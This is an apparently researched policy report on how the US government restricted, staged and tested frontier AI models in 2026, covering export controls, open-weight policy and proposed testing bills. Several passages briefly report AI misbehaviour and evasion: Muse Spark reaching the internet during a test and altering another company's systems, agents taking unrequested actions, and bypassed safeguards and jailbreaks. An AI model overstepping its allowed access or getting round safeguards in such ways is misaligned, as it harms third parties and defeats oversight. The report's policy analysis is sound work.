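Nobody invoked export law, and the delay applied to Americans and foreigners alike. Twelve days is very little time to deny the model to a foreign intelligence service, given that open models take four to seven months to catch up in hacking. A short delay is mainly useful if testers use it to attack the safeguards or the partners use it to repair their own software.

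### Comparing the two tools

| | Export controls by letter | Staged release by request |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate, even after launch | Works from launch day, if officials see the model in time |
| Legal basis | The 2018 act, with doubts about hosted models | The developer's consent |
| Precision | Sorts people by nationality, which developers rarely know | Lets in a short list of organisations and keeps out everyone else |
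| How it ends | The Commerce Department sends another letter | The developer opens access, in practice after officials agree |
| Lawful users | Lose a tool they already rely on | Wait for a tool they have never had |
| Duration in 2026 | 18 days | 12 days |

Both tools shut out honest users along with adversaries. If adversaries ran 1,000 of a service's 10 million accounts, turning off a model for everyone would shut out 9,999 honest accounts for each hostile one. A company that had moved its programmers to Fable on Wednesday had to move them back on Friday night. A staged release of a new model has much the same effect but does less damage, because nobody has built the model into their work yet.

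The Commerce Department could have written a narrower letter, such as one covering only customers in or controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but Anthropic already refused those customers. The adversaries still using its models had got past its checks with false names, resellers or stolen accounts, and they would have evaded a narrower order the same way. Only a complete shutdown was sure to stop them. That is an argument for the breadth of the June order, but it also means the order worked as a product recall. Limiting it to foreigners mattered mainly because export law gave the department power over them.

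A staged release works better when the developer cooperates, because officials can raise concerns before the public has the model and the developer knows who is using it. A staged release fails if the developer refuses, or if officials learn about a problem only after the launch, as they did with Fable. The government may then need an order that binds an unwilling company. Such an order would do less harm if officials explained the reason for it, said what would end the restriction, and set a date for it to expire unless they renewed it.

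Export controls and staged release are of little use once a developer has published a model's weights, and staging the release of an open-weight model only delays their publication.

### The dispute over licensing without a statute

The best defence of the June order begins with Anthropic's own warning in April that its first Mythos model was too good at finding flaws to distribute widely. In June it put a newer model of the same class on public sale with safeguards, and within days a company that both invested in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power showed that the safeguards could be bypassed. Officials asked for a fix before issuing the order. One told Politico that they had pleaded with Anthropic for hours and turned to export controls only as "a last resort", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Sacks argued that it is hard to call a bypass that lets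 people operate a cyberweapon anything but serious.

Officials also had few alternatives. The voluntary framework under Trump's executive order would not be ready until August, and it could not have compelled Anthropic anyway. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless presents the government's legal case that export controls have always covered intangible technology with both civilian and military uses. Rozenshtein also found the legal authority plausible. The government could undo a mistaken shutdown but not an attack on a hospital, so even a fairly small chance of real danger could justify acting.

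This is a fairly good defense of a short emergency pause, but it doesn't explain why the letter gave no reason, or why the government took no action against GPT-5.5 if, as Anthropic found, that model could do the same things. Uren thinks a formal assessment would be better than relying on phone calls from Amazon's chief executive, but also that Anthropic should simply have agreed to look at its safeguards again.

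Critics accuse the administration of creating a licensing system that Congress never approved. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials were trying to withdraw Fable from everyone, including Americans, and used export controls because they knew Anthropic could comply only by shutting it off. By the administration's own account, it asked Anthropic to withdraw the model entirely before it mentioned foreigners, which supports the first of these claims. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, adds the case of GPT-5.6. Two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to limit the model's launch, and it widened access only when officials approved.

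Officials have also made statements that sound like licensing. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that developers who ignore the path in the executive order now know that BIS can use "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of their models. Kessler heads the export control bureau, so his answer gives companies good reason to treat the voluntary path as compulsory.

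Some critics suspect that a grudge motivated the export controls on Anthropic. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a quarrel over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that he had been right to throw it out. Sacks denied any connection. The delay to GPT-5.6 is some evidence for his account, because it shows that the administration was also willing to hold back a company it got on with better. However, the government made a request to OpenAI before its launch, while it issued an order to Anthropic after the company had launched. The difference may reflect how the two companies behaved, but without published criteria, nobody can show that the government would have treated them alike in the same situation.

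Even Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute. So the two sides disagree less about whether the government should have this power than about who must justify using it, to whom, and by what standard. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that officials are left with emergency controls and private pressure because there are no proportionate remedies and no trusted process for evaluating risks.

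The uncertainty can also make it harder for developers to raise money. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the order came, and Fortune (2026) noted that the government's ability to turn off the company's models at will could hinder the sale. Investors could hardly estimate that risk, because the government had never said what would lead it to turn the models off again.

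## Weighing restrictions against open access

The measures of June 2026 worked because a company could switch its models off or choose who got them. A developer can do neither once it has published a model's weights, and users can then also get past the built-in safeguards, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*. A Russian intelligence service can get published weights on the same terms as a school in Ohio, so the only time to prevent that is before publication.

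### What the law says about publishing weights

US export rules mostly do not apply to published information. Under section 734.7 of the export regulations, unclassified technology or software counts as "published" once the public can get it and pass it on freely, for example from a library or an open website. An American professor can therefore email a published paper on chip design to a colleague in Beijing without a licence, and much the same is true for a developer who posts weights for anyone to download. The Biden administration's rule on model weights kept this exclusion, so the rule covered only a narrow class of closed models, as *The open weight paradox* explains.

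The exclusion protects only weights that are already public, so the government could try to stop a release beforehand with a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. It could also add a third exception to the regulations, which already control some published encryption software and files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun.

An exception for model weights would probably lead to a First Amendment lawsuit. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued because he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the program's source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before anyone has heard it. But the court withdrew the ruling to hear the case again, and the government then relaxed its rules. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley*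 that the First Amendment protects source code. A year later, a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

The argument is harder to make for weights than for source code, because nobody writes weights line by line or can read them as they would a program. But researchers study published weights to learn how models work, and a developer can argue that publishing them is how it shares its results. Much would depend on the form of the restriction. A rule with public criteria, a short deadline and a quick appeal to a judge would have a better chance in court than a private letter that gives no reasons.

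### From the advice of 2024 to the exemption of 2026

The government had already considered whether to restrict open weights in a July 2024 report, written under Biden's executive order on AI by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department. The NTIA examined how much risk open models add beyond the risk from closed models and other existing tools, and found too little evidence to justify restrictions. It advised the government to monitor open models, decide which signs of danger would matter, and be ready to act if they appeared.

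That advice was reasonable for the models of 2024. By 2026 there was more reason for concern, since Kimi K3 had taken over an undefended test network. The NTIA wanted the government to watch for evidence like this.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promoted open models. It left developers to decide whether to publish weights, but directed the government to create a supportive environment for those that do. As Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the US government had come to see open models as having "geostrategic value" because the rest of the world might build on them.

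In the summer of 2026, some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for distillation. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions. Even Anthropic, which sells closed models, opposed a blanket ban, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

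The White House then went far in the other direction. Its unpublished voluntary testing framework would exempt open-weight models entirely, three people familiar with it told Politico (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Trump's executive order does not distinguish open-weight models from others. A national security technology strategy dated August 2026 does not explain the policy either, and Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, found no mention of open weights in its 24 pages. The White House still had to produce a separate plan for AI. For the time being, the exemption was the clearest sign of American policy on open weights.

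### Whether limits would leave the world to Chinese models

Most governments, universities and startups will never have the money to build a frontier model, and many can't afford to depend on a closed one. They will adapt an open model to their own language and laws. Just Security argues that if the United States stopped developing open models, these users would turn to Chinese ones, and China's progress would probably not slow down. That shift would affect security as well as trade, because CAISI found DeepSeek's models much easier to hijack than American ones. A Kenyan bank that builds on a DeepSeek model, for example, may be more vulnerable to theft.

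Chinese open models are already popular. Researchers at MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face found that Chinese models made up about 17 percent of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, compared with about 16 percent for American models. Those figures are over a year old, and downloads are a rough measure of use, because one company's software may download the same file thousands of times and a million people may use a model through a website without downloading it. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that by August 2026, American startups and larger companies were widely using Chinese open models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) says that most of the capable open models were Chinese by then, and calls on Washington to make safer American ones a national priority.

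China gained its lead in open models while American developers were free to publish their own. The leading American developers mostly chose to sell access instead, which makes business sense. Restrictions could widen China's lead, but they didn't create it, and a promise never to impose them won't end it. Hedlin's proposal at least addresses the shortage of good American open models.

The argument is also much stronger against a general ban than against a limit on a few dangerous models. A teacher translating lessons into Swahili doesn't need a model that can break into Chrome. But hacking skill comes largely from programming skill, as Moonshot found when it tried to remove the hacking skill and keep the programming skill. A strict limit on hacking ability could stop American companies from publishing good programming models, which are among the models foreign businesses most want.

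### Models too dangerous for anyone to publish

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that a general ban on open models is a terrible idea. But he thinks open models should go through the same safety review as closed ones, and that nobody should be allowed to distribute a model that fails.

His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a cybersecurity test, version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August 2026, weeks after the model went on sale. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. Under the reported exemption, the newer version could skip the government's review because Meta plans to give up control of it, even though giving up control is a reason to test it more carefully.

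MacCarthy also describes an experiment by Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit. Yoon asked a Chinese open model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. The experiment shows that the model no longer refused such requests, but not that its answer would have worked, which a tester would need to know before recommending a ban.

Some people object that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. One answer is to test open models with their safeguards already removed and publish the weights only if the result is acceptable. MacCarthy instead replies that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, through distillation or further training. That reply is rather weak, because a developer can close the account of someone who tries it.

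Enforcing a ban is harder. MacCarthy would apply it to the websites that distribute weights, such as Hugging Face, and to the cloud companies that run them. This could keep a dangerous model away from ordinary companies and careless criminals. Khawam (2026) similarly thinks that controls can still work after publication if they apply at the right chokepoints (*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). But a Chinese intelligence service can download a Chinese model from a Chinese website and run it on its own chips. MacCarthy accepts that US law can't reach it there and proposes offering Beijing access to the American market as an incentive to cooperate.

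A review before publication could keep an American model from foreign adversaries, at least until they build or steal one as capable, but banning a Chinese model in the United States would do almost nothing to keep it from them. Requiring publishers to check who downloads their weights would destroy open access, as Just Security points out, and the checks would fail the first time an approved user passed the file on.

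### What restrictions on hosted models cost

A hosted model is easier to restrict, but the restriction still burdens honest users. Ferren described some of these burdens in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, published ten days after the order of June 2026. Ferren had worked on cyber strategy at the Pentagon before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

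The restrictions hurt defenders first. The White House had wanted companies and agencies to use the new models to fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries got similar tools. The first American organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 had been without it for 14 days, about a tenth of the time between the order and Moonshot's deadline for publishing a comparable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Other partners waited longer. Parts of the NSA, which judges models' hacking ability for the government, also lost access (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

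Ferren wants as many defenders as possible to have such tools, even if some attackers get them too. Security specialists have long taken this approach with bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws but also reveal flaws that attackers can use. The approach depends on fast repairs, and the Firefox tests of GLM 5.3 showed that attackers may be quicker than the update. A hospital that takes three months to install an update gains little when someone finds the flaw early, and may be worse off if attackers can use the repair to find the flaw.

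Access also costs money. Anthropic and others have paid for some defenders' use of their models, but Ferren expects this to become harder once the companies have shareholders to answer to. He suggests that the government pay instead, and that it arrange tests of open-source programs and industrial control systems, which get too little attention. He also supports tighter chip controls and action against distillation, but he objects to restricting models suddenly and without clear criteria.

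Restrictions can also hinder safety research. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be making such weapons more likely. For example, a company that wants a foreign virologist to check whether its model gives dangerous advice may have to show the virologist controlled information, which can itself count as an export.

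In June, the order also kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models whose safeguards the company was trying to fix. A company that expects this to happen again has a reason to give its most sensitive jobs to citizens and permanent residents, even when someone else would do them better.

The ban's most lasting damage may be abroad. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. Ferren argues that American security depends on allies using these models. American bases in Japan, for instance, get power, water and telephone service from local companies, so a flaw in a Japanese utility's software is also a problem for the American military. Frontier models could help find such flaws. In two pilot projects, British officials used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots in government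 systems, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

A foreign customer who has suddenly lost access to an American model may well keep a Chinese open model as a backup, because nobody can take back open weights once they are released. This also makes open weights hard for officials to control.

### The dispute over British testing

Britain's AI Security Institute was among the first to be affected by American caution. In early September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations without giving it to the institute. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) said this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that people in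 Britain had begun to worry that only Washington would get to review frontier models.

The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The institute reportedly had no early access to these either (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

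A senior American official said that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners got the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". But British testers helped attack Fable's safeguards before its launch in June, which is hard to reconcile with that policy unless the Americans had gone first then too.

It makes some sense for the developer's home country to test first. Each extra group with access to an unreleased model could leak it, and the home country can act fastest on a bad result. But the delay can easily use up all the time other countries have for testing. If the Americans use all 30 days that Trump's order allows them, and the British have to wait for them to finish, the British start on the same day as the trusted partners, too late for the developer to fix any problem they find before those partners get the model.

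The institute could still test Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models after launch, as any customer could, but not Mythos 5.1, which only American organisations had. Shutting the institute out also left the public with less independent evidence about new American models, including the evidence needed to judge whether restricting them was worthwhile. CAISI had largely stopped publishing its findings by then, while the British institute was still reporting on how far open models lag in hacking and had caught AI agents taking actions that nobody had asked for.

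The White House reversed course within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could once again share models with the institute before release (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, confirmed it the next day. He said he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

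### Choosing how to release one model

Suppose an American developer has trained a model that can find 10,000 serious flaws in common software that other available models cannot. Testers expect an equally capable Chinese open-weight model in six months. The developer can publish the weights, offer hosted access to screened customers, begin with a small group of partners, or keep the model to itself.

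A simple way to compare these options is to count how long attackers can exploit the flaws. If attackers have full use of a capable model for a month while one flaw remains unfixed, that month counts as one "flaw-month". If they get only 5 percent of the use they want, the month counts as 0.05 flaw-months.

This example assumes that defenders repair 1,500 flaws a month when everybody has the weights, 1,200 with screened hosted access and 500 when only the partners have the model. Adversaries get 5 percent of the use they want under hosted access, through stolen accounts and jailbreaks, and 1 percent under partner-only access. The staged release lasts two months and then becomes ordinary hosted access. Once the Chinese model arrives, attackers have full use and defenders repair 1,500 flaws a month, whatever the developer chose.

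With hosted access from the start, defenders repair 7,200 flaws in the first six months. An average of 6,400 remain open during that time, which gives attackers 6,400 × 6 × 0.05 = 1,920 flaw-months. Repairing the last 2,800 takes nearly two more months, with attackers now at full strength, and adds about 2,600 flaw-months, for a total of about 4,500.

| Option | Flaws repaired in six months | Adversaries' use in that time | Total flaw-months | Ease of reversal |
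|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 9,000 | 100% | 33,300 | Impossible |
| Screened hosted access | 7,200 | 5% | 4,500 | Developer can close accounts or switch the model off, but customers lose a tool they rely on |
| Staged release | 5,800 | 1%, then 5% | 7,400 | Easy in the first two months, while there are few users |
| No release | 0 | None | 33,300 | Developer can release it later, but can't recover the lost time |

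Open release and no release work equally well, because in both cases attackers and defenders get the same tool on the same day. Withholding the model only delays that day by six months. Withholding it would work better if the developer used those months to find flaws itself and get them repaired.

On these numbers, screened hosted access is the best choice. A cautious official might still prefer the staged release, because the 5 percent is a guess, and if it is wrong, it is better to find out while only a few organisations have the model. The developer could also publish the weights after six months. By then adversaries would have an equal model, so publication would give them little, and foreign users would gain an American alternative to the Chinese model. Some of those users, though, would already have built their products on the Chinese model.

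### Facts that would change the choice

The strength of the safeguards matters most. If adversaries could get more than about 29 percent of the use they wanted from hosted access, the staged release would do better. If they could get more than about 41 percent, the developer should limit access to its partners until the Chinese model is released. A universal jailbreak could easily raise the share that high, so finding one during testing would be a good reason to delay a wide launch.

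The case for wider access also depends on whether more users would mean more repairs. A small group of partners found thousands of flaws with the first Mythos model, so there may be too few programmers to fix flaws rather than too few people to find them. If programmers can repair only 500 flaws a month, however many customers have the model, wider access helps attackers without speeding up repairs, and the partners should keep the model to themselves for longer.

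The decision matters less when the lag is shorter. If an equally capable Chinese model is due in six months, hosted access cuts the flaw-months by 86 percent compared with open release. The reduction is only about 21 percent if the model is due in a month, which may not justify much inconvenience to honest customers.

If a model's main danger is that it could help someone build a biological weapon, defenders gain much less from early access, because people's vulnerability to disease can't be patched like a software flaw. Delay is also valuable if governments use the time to prepare vaccines and improve detection. The case for not publishing the weights of such a model is therefore much stronger, though hosted access with strict safeguards may still be acceptable.

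Finally, the developer has to be able to guard the model. Suppose it withholds the model from everyone, but a thief copies the weights on the first day. Attackers then have full use of the model for six months while defenders have none, and the total rises to about 93,300 flaw-months, nearly three times the total from publishing the weights. A developer that can't protect a model this dangerous should get it to defenders quickly.

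## Deciding what powers the testing agency should have

In June 2026 CAISI could test models but had no power to restrict them. BIS had that power and could use it without testing the model. Two members of Congress and two AI companies proposed other arrangements that year.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors two bills. The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would write CAISI into law as a voluntary testing body, and the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposes the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would require developers to give the NSA each frontier model before release. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for compulsory tests without a veto. Anthropic circulated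 a confidential draft bill among a few congressional offices, and Politico obtained it and reported on it on 16 October (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

| | H.R. 9363 | Warner's bill | FRONTIER Act | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI | NSA | Private assessors with a Commerce Department licence | CAISI, plus private assessors it certifies | Private evaluators who register with the Commerce Department |
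| Compulsory? | No | Yes, 21 days before release | Yes, for the largest developers | Yes, once CAISI has the capacity | Yes |
| Who can block a model | Nobody | Nobody, but developers pay fines for bypassing the NSA | Commerce Secretary | Nobody | A federal court, if the department asks |
| Foreign adversaries | CAISI compares their models with American ones | NSA advises developers on preventing foreign misuse | Emergency orders can single out groups of users | Tighter chip controls | No specific rule in press accounts |
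| Funding | $20 million a year | No sum for testing | No sum; developers hire the assessors | "Sufficient", with no figure | Developers may pay the evaluators |
| Secrecy | CAISI may publish, but needs consent to release company information | NSA protects classified and company information | Developers publish edited assessments | Developers publish the findings | Evaluators report imminent risks to the department |
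| Appeal | Nothing to appeal | Seven days to comply before enforcement | Hearing in the department, then a court | None against findings | The court decides before any block |
| Latest status | Through committee on 25 June | Text published without a bill number | Introduced on 23 July | Proposal of 2 June | Anthropic promised changes in October |

None of the bills had become law by early December. The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously, but by 17 September none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House then went home until after the November elections (McDaniel, 2026, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*). The FRONTIER Act had five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for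 advanced AI*), and in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a September committee vote on it (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't become law by then lapses and has to be reintroduced.

### What the proposals would do about foreign adversaries

H.R. 9363 treats adversaries mainly as makers of AI. CAISI would evaluate systems from the United States and from adversary countries, and the Commerce Secretary would send Congress a comparison every year. Nobody would have to withhold a model because of the results.

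Warner's bill goes furthest in addressing foreign use of American models. After testing a model, the NSA would advise its developer on how to keep foreign actors from using it to break into critical infrastructure, develop weapons or extend surveillance. The scope of this advice is much broader than the hacking threshold in Executive Order 14409, and it includes the kind of surveillance that Chinese and Iranian security offices did with Claude. However, the developer could ignore the advice, and "foreign actors" covers a French company as well as a Russian intelligence service.

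The emergency section of the FRONTIER Act contains the most precise tool for limiting adversaries' use, though it doesn't mention adversaries. An order could restrict a model for only "particular persons or categories of persons", or only "through particular means or channels of access". For example, the Secretary could stop a developer from selling access through resellers without affecting its other customers. An order could also apply only while a particular safeguard is missing.

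The Secretary could use this power only against an "imminent catastrophic risk". Roughly, this means that the model would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. Anthropic's draft has nearly the same threshold. Most foreign misuse discovered so far falls well below it. The Chinese group that attacked about 30 organisations in September 2025 and the Russian group that copied a drone maker's software were both after data. The FRONTIER Act counts intangible property, so a theft of secrets worth over $1 billion might qualify, but ordinary espionage wouldn't. Officials would still depend on export controls and the developers' own customer checks to counter ordinary espionage.

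The act also leaves it unclear whether the Secretary can act on a model when a Chinese model is just as dangerous. Suppose Claude can help someone build a cyberweapon, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, can help equally well. The definition covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", so Anthropic could argue that the Secretary has no power to act. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than an AI model, so the Secretary could argue that help from Kimi doesn't count as publicly available. Congress should settle this, because withholding a model achieves little once adversaries have an equally capable one.

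### Choosing between CAISI and the NSA

Warner's bill would have developers give the NSA's AI security centre access to each frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. The NSA knows how foreign services attack networks, and it has secure facilities. The NSA would also let power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure test how a new model affects their systems before its public release.

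But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, and a frontier model that it can run without the developer's involvement would be useful for that. If the model finds a flaw in a popular router, some NSA officials will want the manufacturer to fix it and others will want to keep it secret and exploit it. Foreign customers may suspect the agency of tampering with models it has tested, even if it never does. Collecting every American developer's weights in one place would also create a major target for spies, although the NSA could reduce that danger by testing models on the developers' own servers. The NSA would also need outside experts to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

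Under Warner's bill, the NSA would share the work with a board at NIST, which would figure out how to identify the abilities that make a model dangerous. Its members would come from several agencies, including the NSA, and from outside government, and they would need top-secret clearances. Some could work for AI companies, but they would have to stay out of votes that directly benefited their employers.

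H.R. 9363 would leave testing with CAISI, with the intelligence agencies as advisers. The bill would let CAISI run classified evaluations and send its assessments directly to the National Security Council, making it harder for its superiors in the Commerce Department to suppress an unwelcome result. OpenAI wants CAISI to have access to classified computers and a director who reports to the Commerce Secretary or another Cabinet-level official. The two agencies can already work together. On 16 October, they and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train and test AI agents, Lau and colleagues report.

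CAISI seems the better choice for a tester whose results have to convince courts and foreign customers, provided that NSA specialists help with the hacking tests. Its main weakness is a lack of money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year, though Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. Obernolte himself called that insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but he withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI needed.

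A rough calculation supports his concern. If five developers each released a frontier model every 49 days, as one did in early 2026, CAISI would have about 37 models a year to test. Even if it spent nothing on Chinese models or technical standards, a budget of $20 million would allow roughly $540,000 for each model, and $100 million would allow $2.7 million. H.R. 9363 also lets the centre hire only 15 experts on special salaries, of up to the vice president's pay. The centre would close after five years, although the bill authorises six years of funding.

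Under OpenAI's plan, if CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. This rule protects companies from indefinite delays, but it would also let Congress make a compulsory test meaningless by underfunding CAISI. Allowing a short extension when early results look dangerous would reduce that risk.

### Who decides what to publish

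Officials reportedly told CAISI in June to pause its public reports. H.R. 9363 wouldn't have prevented this, because it lets the director publish evaluations but doesn't require it. CAISI would also need a company's consent to release anything the company had supplied, which might include the results of testing an unreleased model. CAISI can download Chinese open-weight models without anyone's help, so it could publish those results freely, but the public also needs results for American models to compare them with.

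The FRONTIER Act has stronger rules on publication. The largest developers would have 30 days to publish each assessment of how they manage catastrophic risks. They could remove details to protect trade secrets, security or privacy, but would have to describe what they removed and why. If federal or state lawyers thought a developer had removed too much, they could ask the Commerce Department to review it.

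OpenAI's blueprint also leaves publication to developers, who would disclose CAISI's findings and explain their response. Because a company can make an alarming result sound reassuring, the law should require CAISI to publish its own short summary by a fixed date. CAISI could leave out the attack methods and list what it had omitted. An official could then suppress an inconvenient report only by breaking the law or persuading Congress to change it.

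### Whether the tester should have a veto

Developers give CAISI unreleased models, often with the safeguards switched off, partly because CAISI can't use the results to block sales. If it could, developers might tell it less. Suppose a new model would earn $20 million a day, and being completely frank with CAISI would raise the chance of a 45-day suspension by ten percentage points. Being frank would cost the developer an expected $90 million. Its lawyers might well tell the engineers to answer only the questions CAISI asks and not to mention a strange test result.

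American aviation separates the reporting of mistakes from punishment. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, the space agency, because they would be less willing to report them to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can take away their licences.

H.R. 9363 takes the same idea much further. It would bar any government in the United States, federal or local, from using information that a company gave CAISI to regulate the company's related activities. This would encourage companies to share bad news. But if a developer told CAISI that its model could shut down a power grid, BIS might not be able to use that information to restrict the model. The clause may not cover CAISI's own test results, but the text is unclear.

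The clause would fit badly with the FRONTIER Act. If Congress passed both of Obernolte's bills, the Commerce Secretary might have to justify an emergency order without the best evidence in the department's files. A narrower clause could forbid fines for anything a company voluntarily admits but still let officials use the information in an emergency.

There is also a serious argument for a veto, because people can ignore a tester who has no power. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report of 29 September that OpenAI staff had complained of lax supervision of model tests, and that executives brushed the complaints aside to avoid delaying releases. A company that can ignore its own staff can probably ignore a small agency in the Commerce Department. However, the day before that report, OpenAI had announced that it would withhold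 GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, although no agency had the power to make it do so. Developers sometimes act on bad test results voluntarily, but the government can't rely on them to do so.

A veto also lets the agency make developers answer its questions. Drug companies give the Food and Drug Administration their trial results because they can't sell a new drug without its approval. But this power works best when officials know what to ask for, and the developer usually knows far more about a new model than officials do.

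Fines put less pressure on developers, at least at the level Warner proposes. A developer that released a model without giving the NSA access would have seven days to withdraw it and comply before fines of at least $100,000 a day began. For a model that earned $20 million a day, the minimum fine for 21 days would be $2.1 million, or about two and a half hours of sales. A court could impose more, but a company in a hurry might take that risk. Violating an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could bring fines of up to $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

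Congress could also keep the tester and the decision-maker separate but require the decision-maker to respond to the tester's findings. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't make rules. When it sends the Secretary of Transportation a recommendation, the Secretary has 90 days to answer in writing. CAISI could have a similar right to a response, with a much shorter deadline. If it found a grave danger, the Commerce Secretary would have perhaps five days to restrict the model or explain why not. Developers would still have some reason to be guarded with CAISI, but less than if CAISI itself could stop a release.

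The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to this. An assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would only have to consider acting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes no role for CAISI in the process. The assessors would be private organisations that the developers choose and hire.

That choice gives assessors a reason to be lenient, since one who reports bad news may not be hired again. To limit the problem, the FRONTIER Act would require assessors to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and a new under secretary could revoke their licences. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Even then,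 evaluators would have a reason to please developers that might hire them again. CAISI doesn't need repeat business from developers, which is a good reason to let it check a sample of the private assessments.

### Checks on the power to block a model

Somebody may need to stop a model within hours, but the same power could let a politician punish a company or help its rival. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this with a detailed procedure:

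1. The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary judgement that the danger is imminent. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first. If there is no time for that, the Secretary has to explain why in writing.
2. The order describes the danger, the restrictions and what would end them. Congress receives a copy within three days.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and reach a decision, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
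4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary has to issue a final order with a written finding and publish it, apart from sensitive details.
5. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it repeatedly, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.
6. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can cancel it if it is, for example, arbitrary or unlawful.

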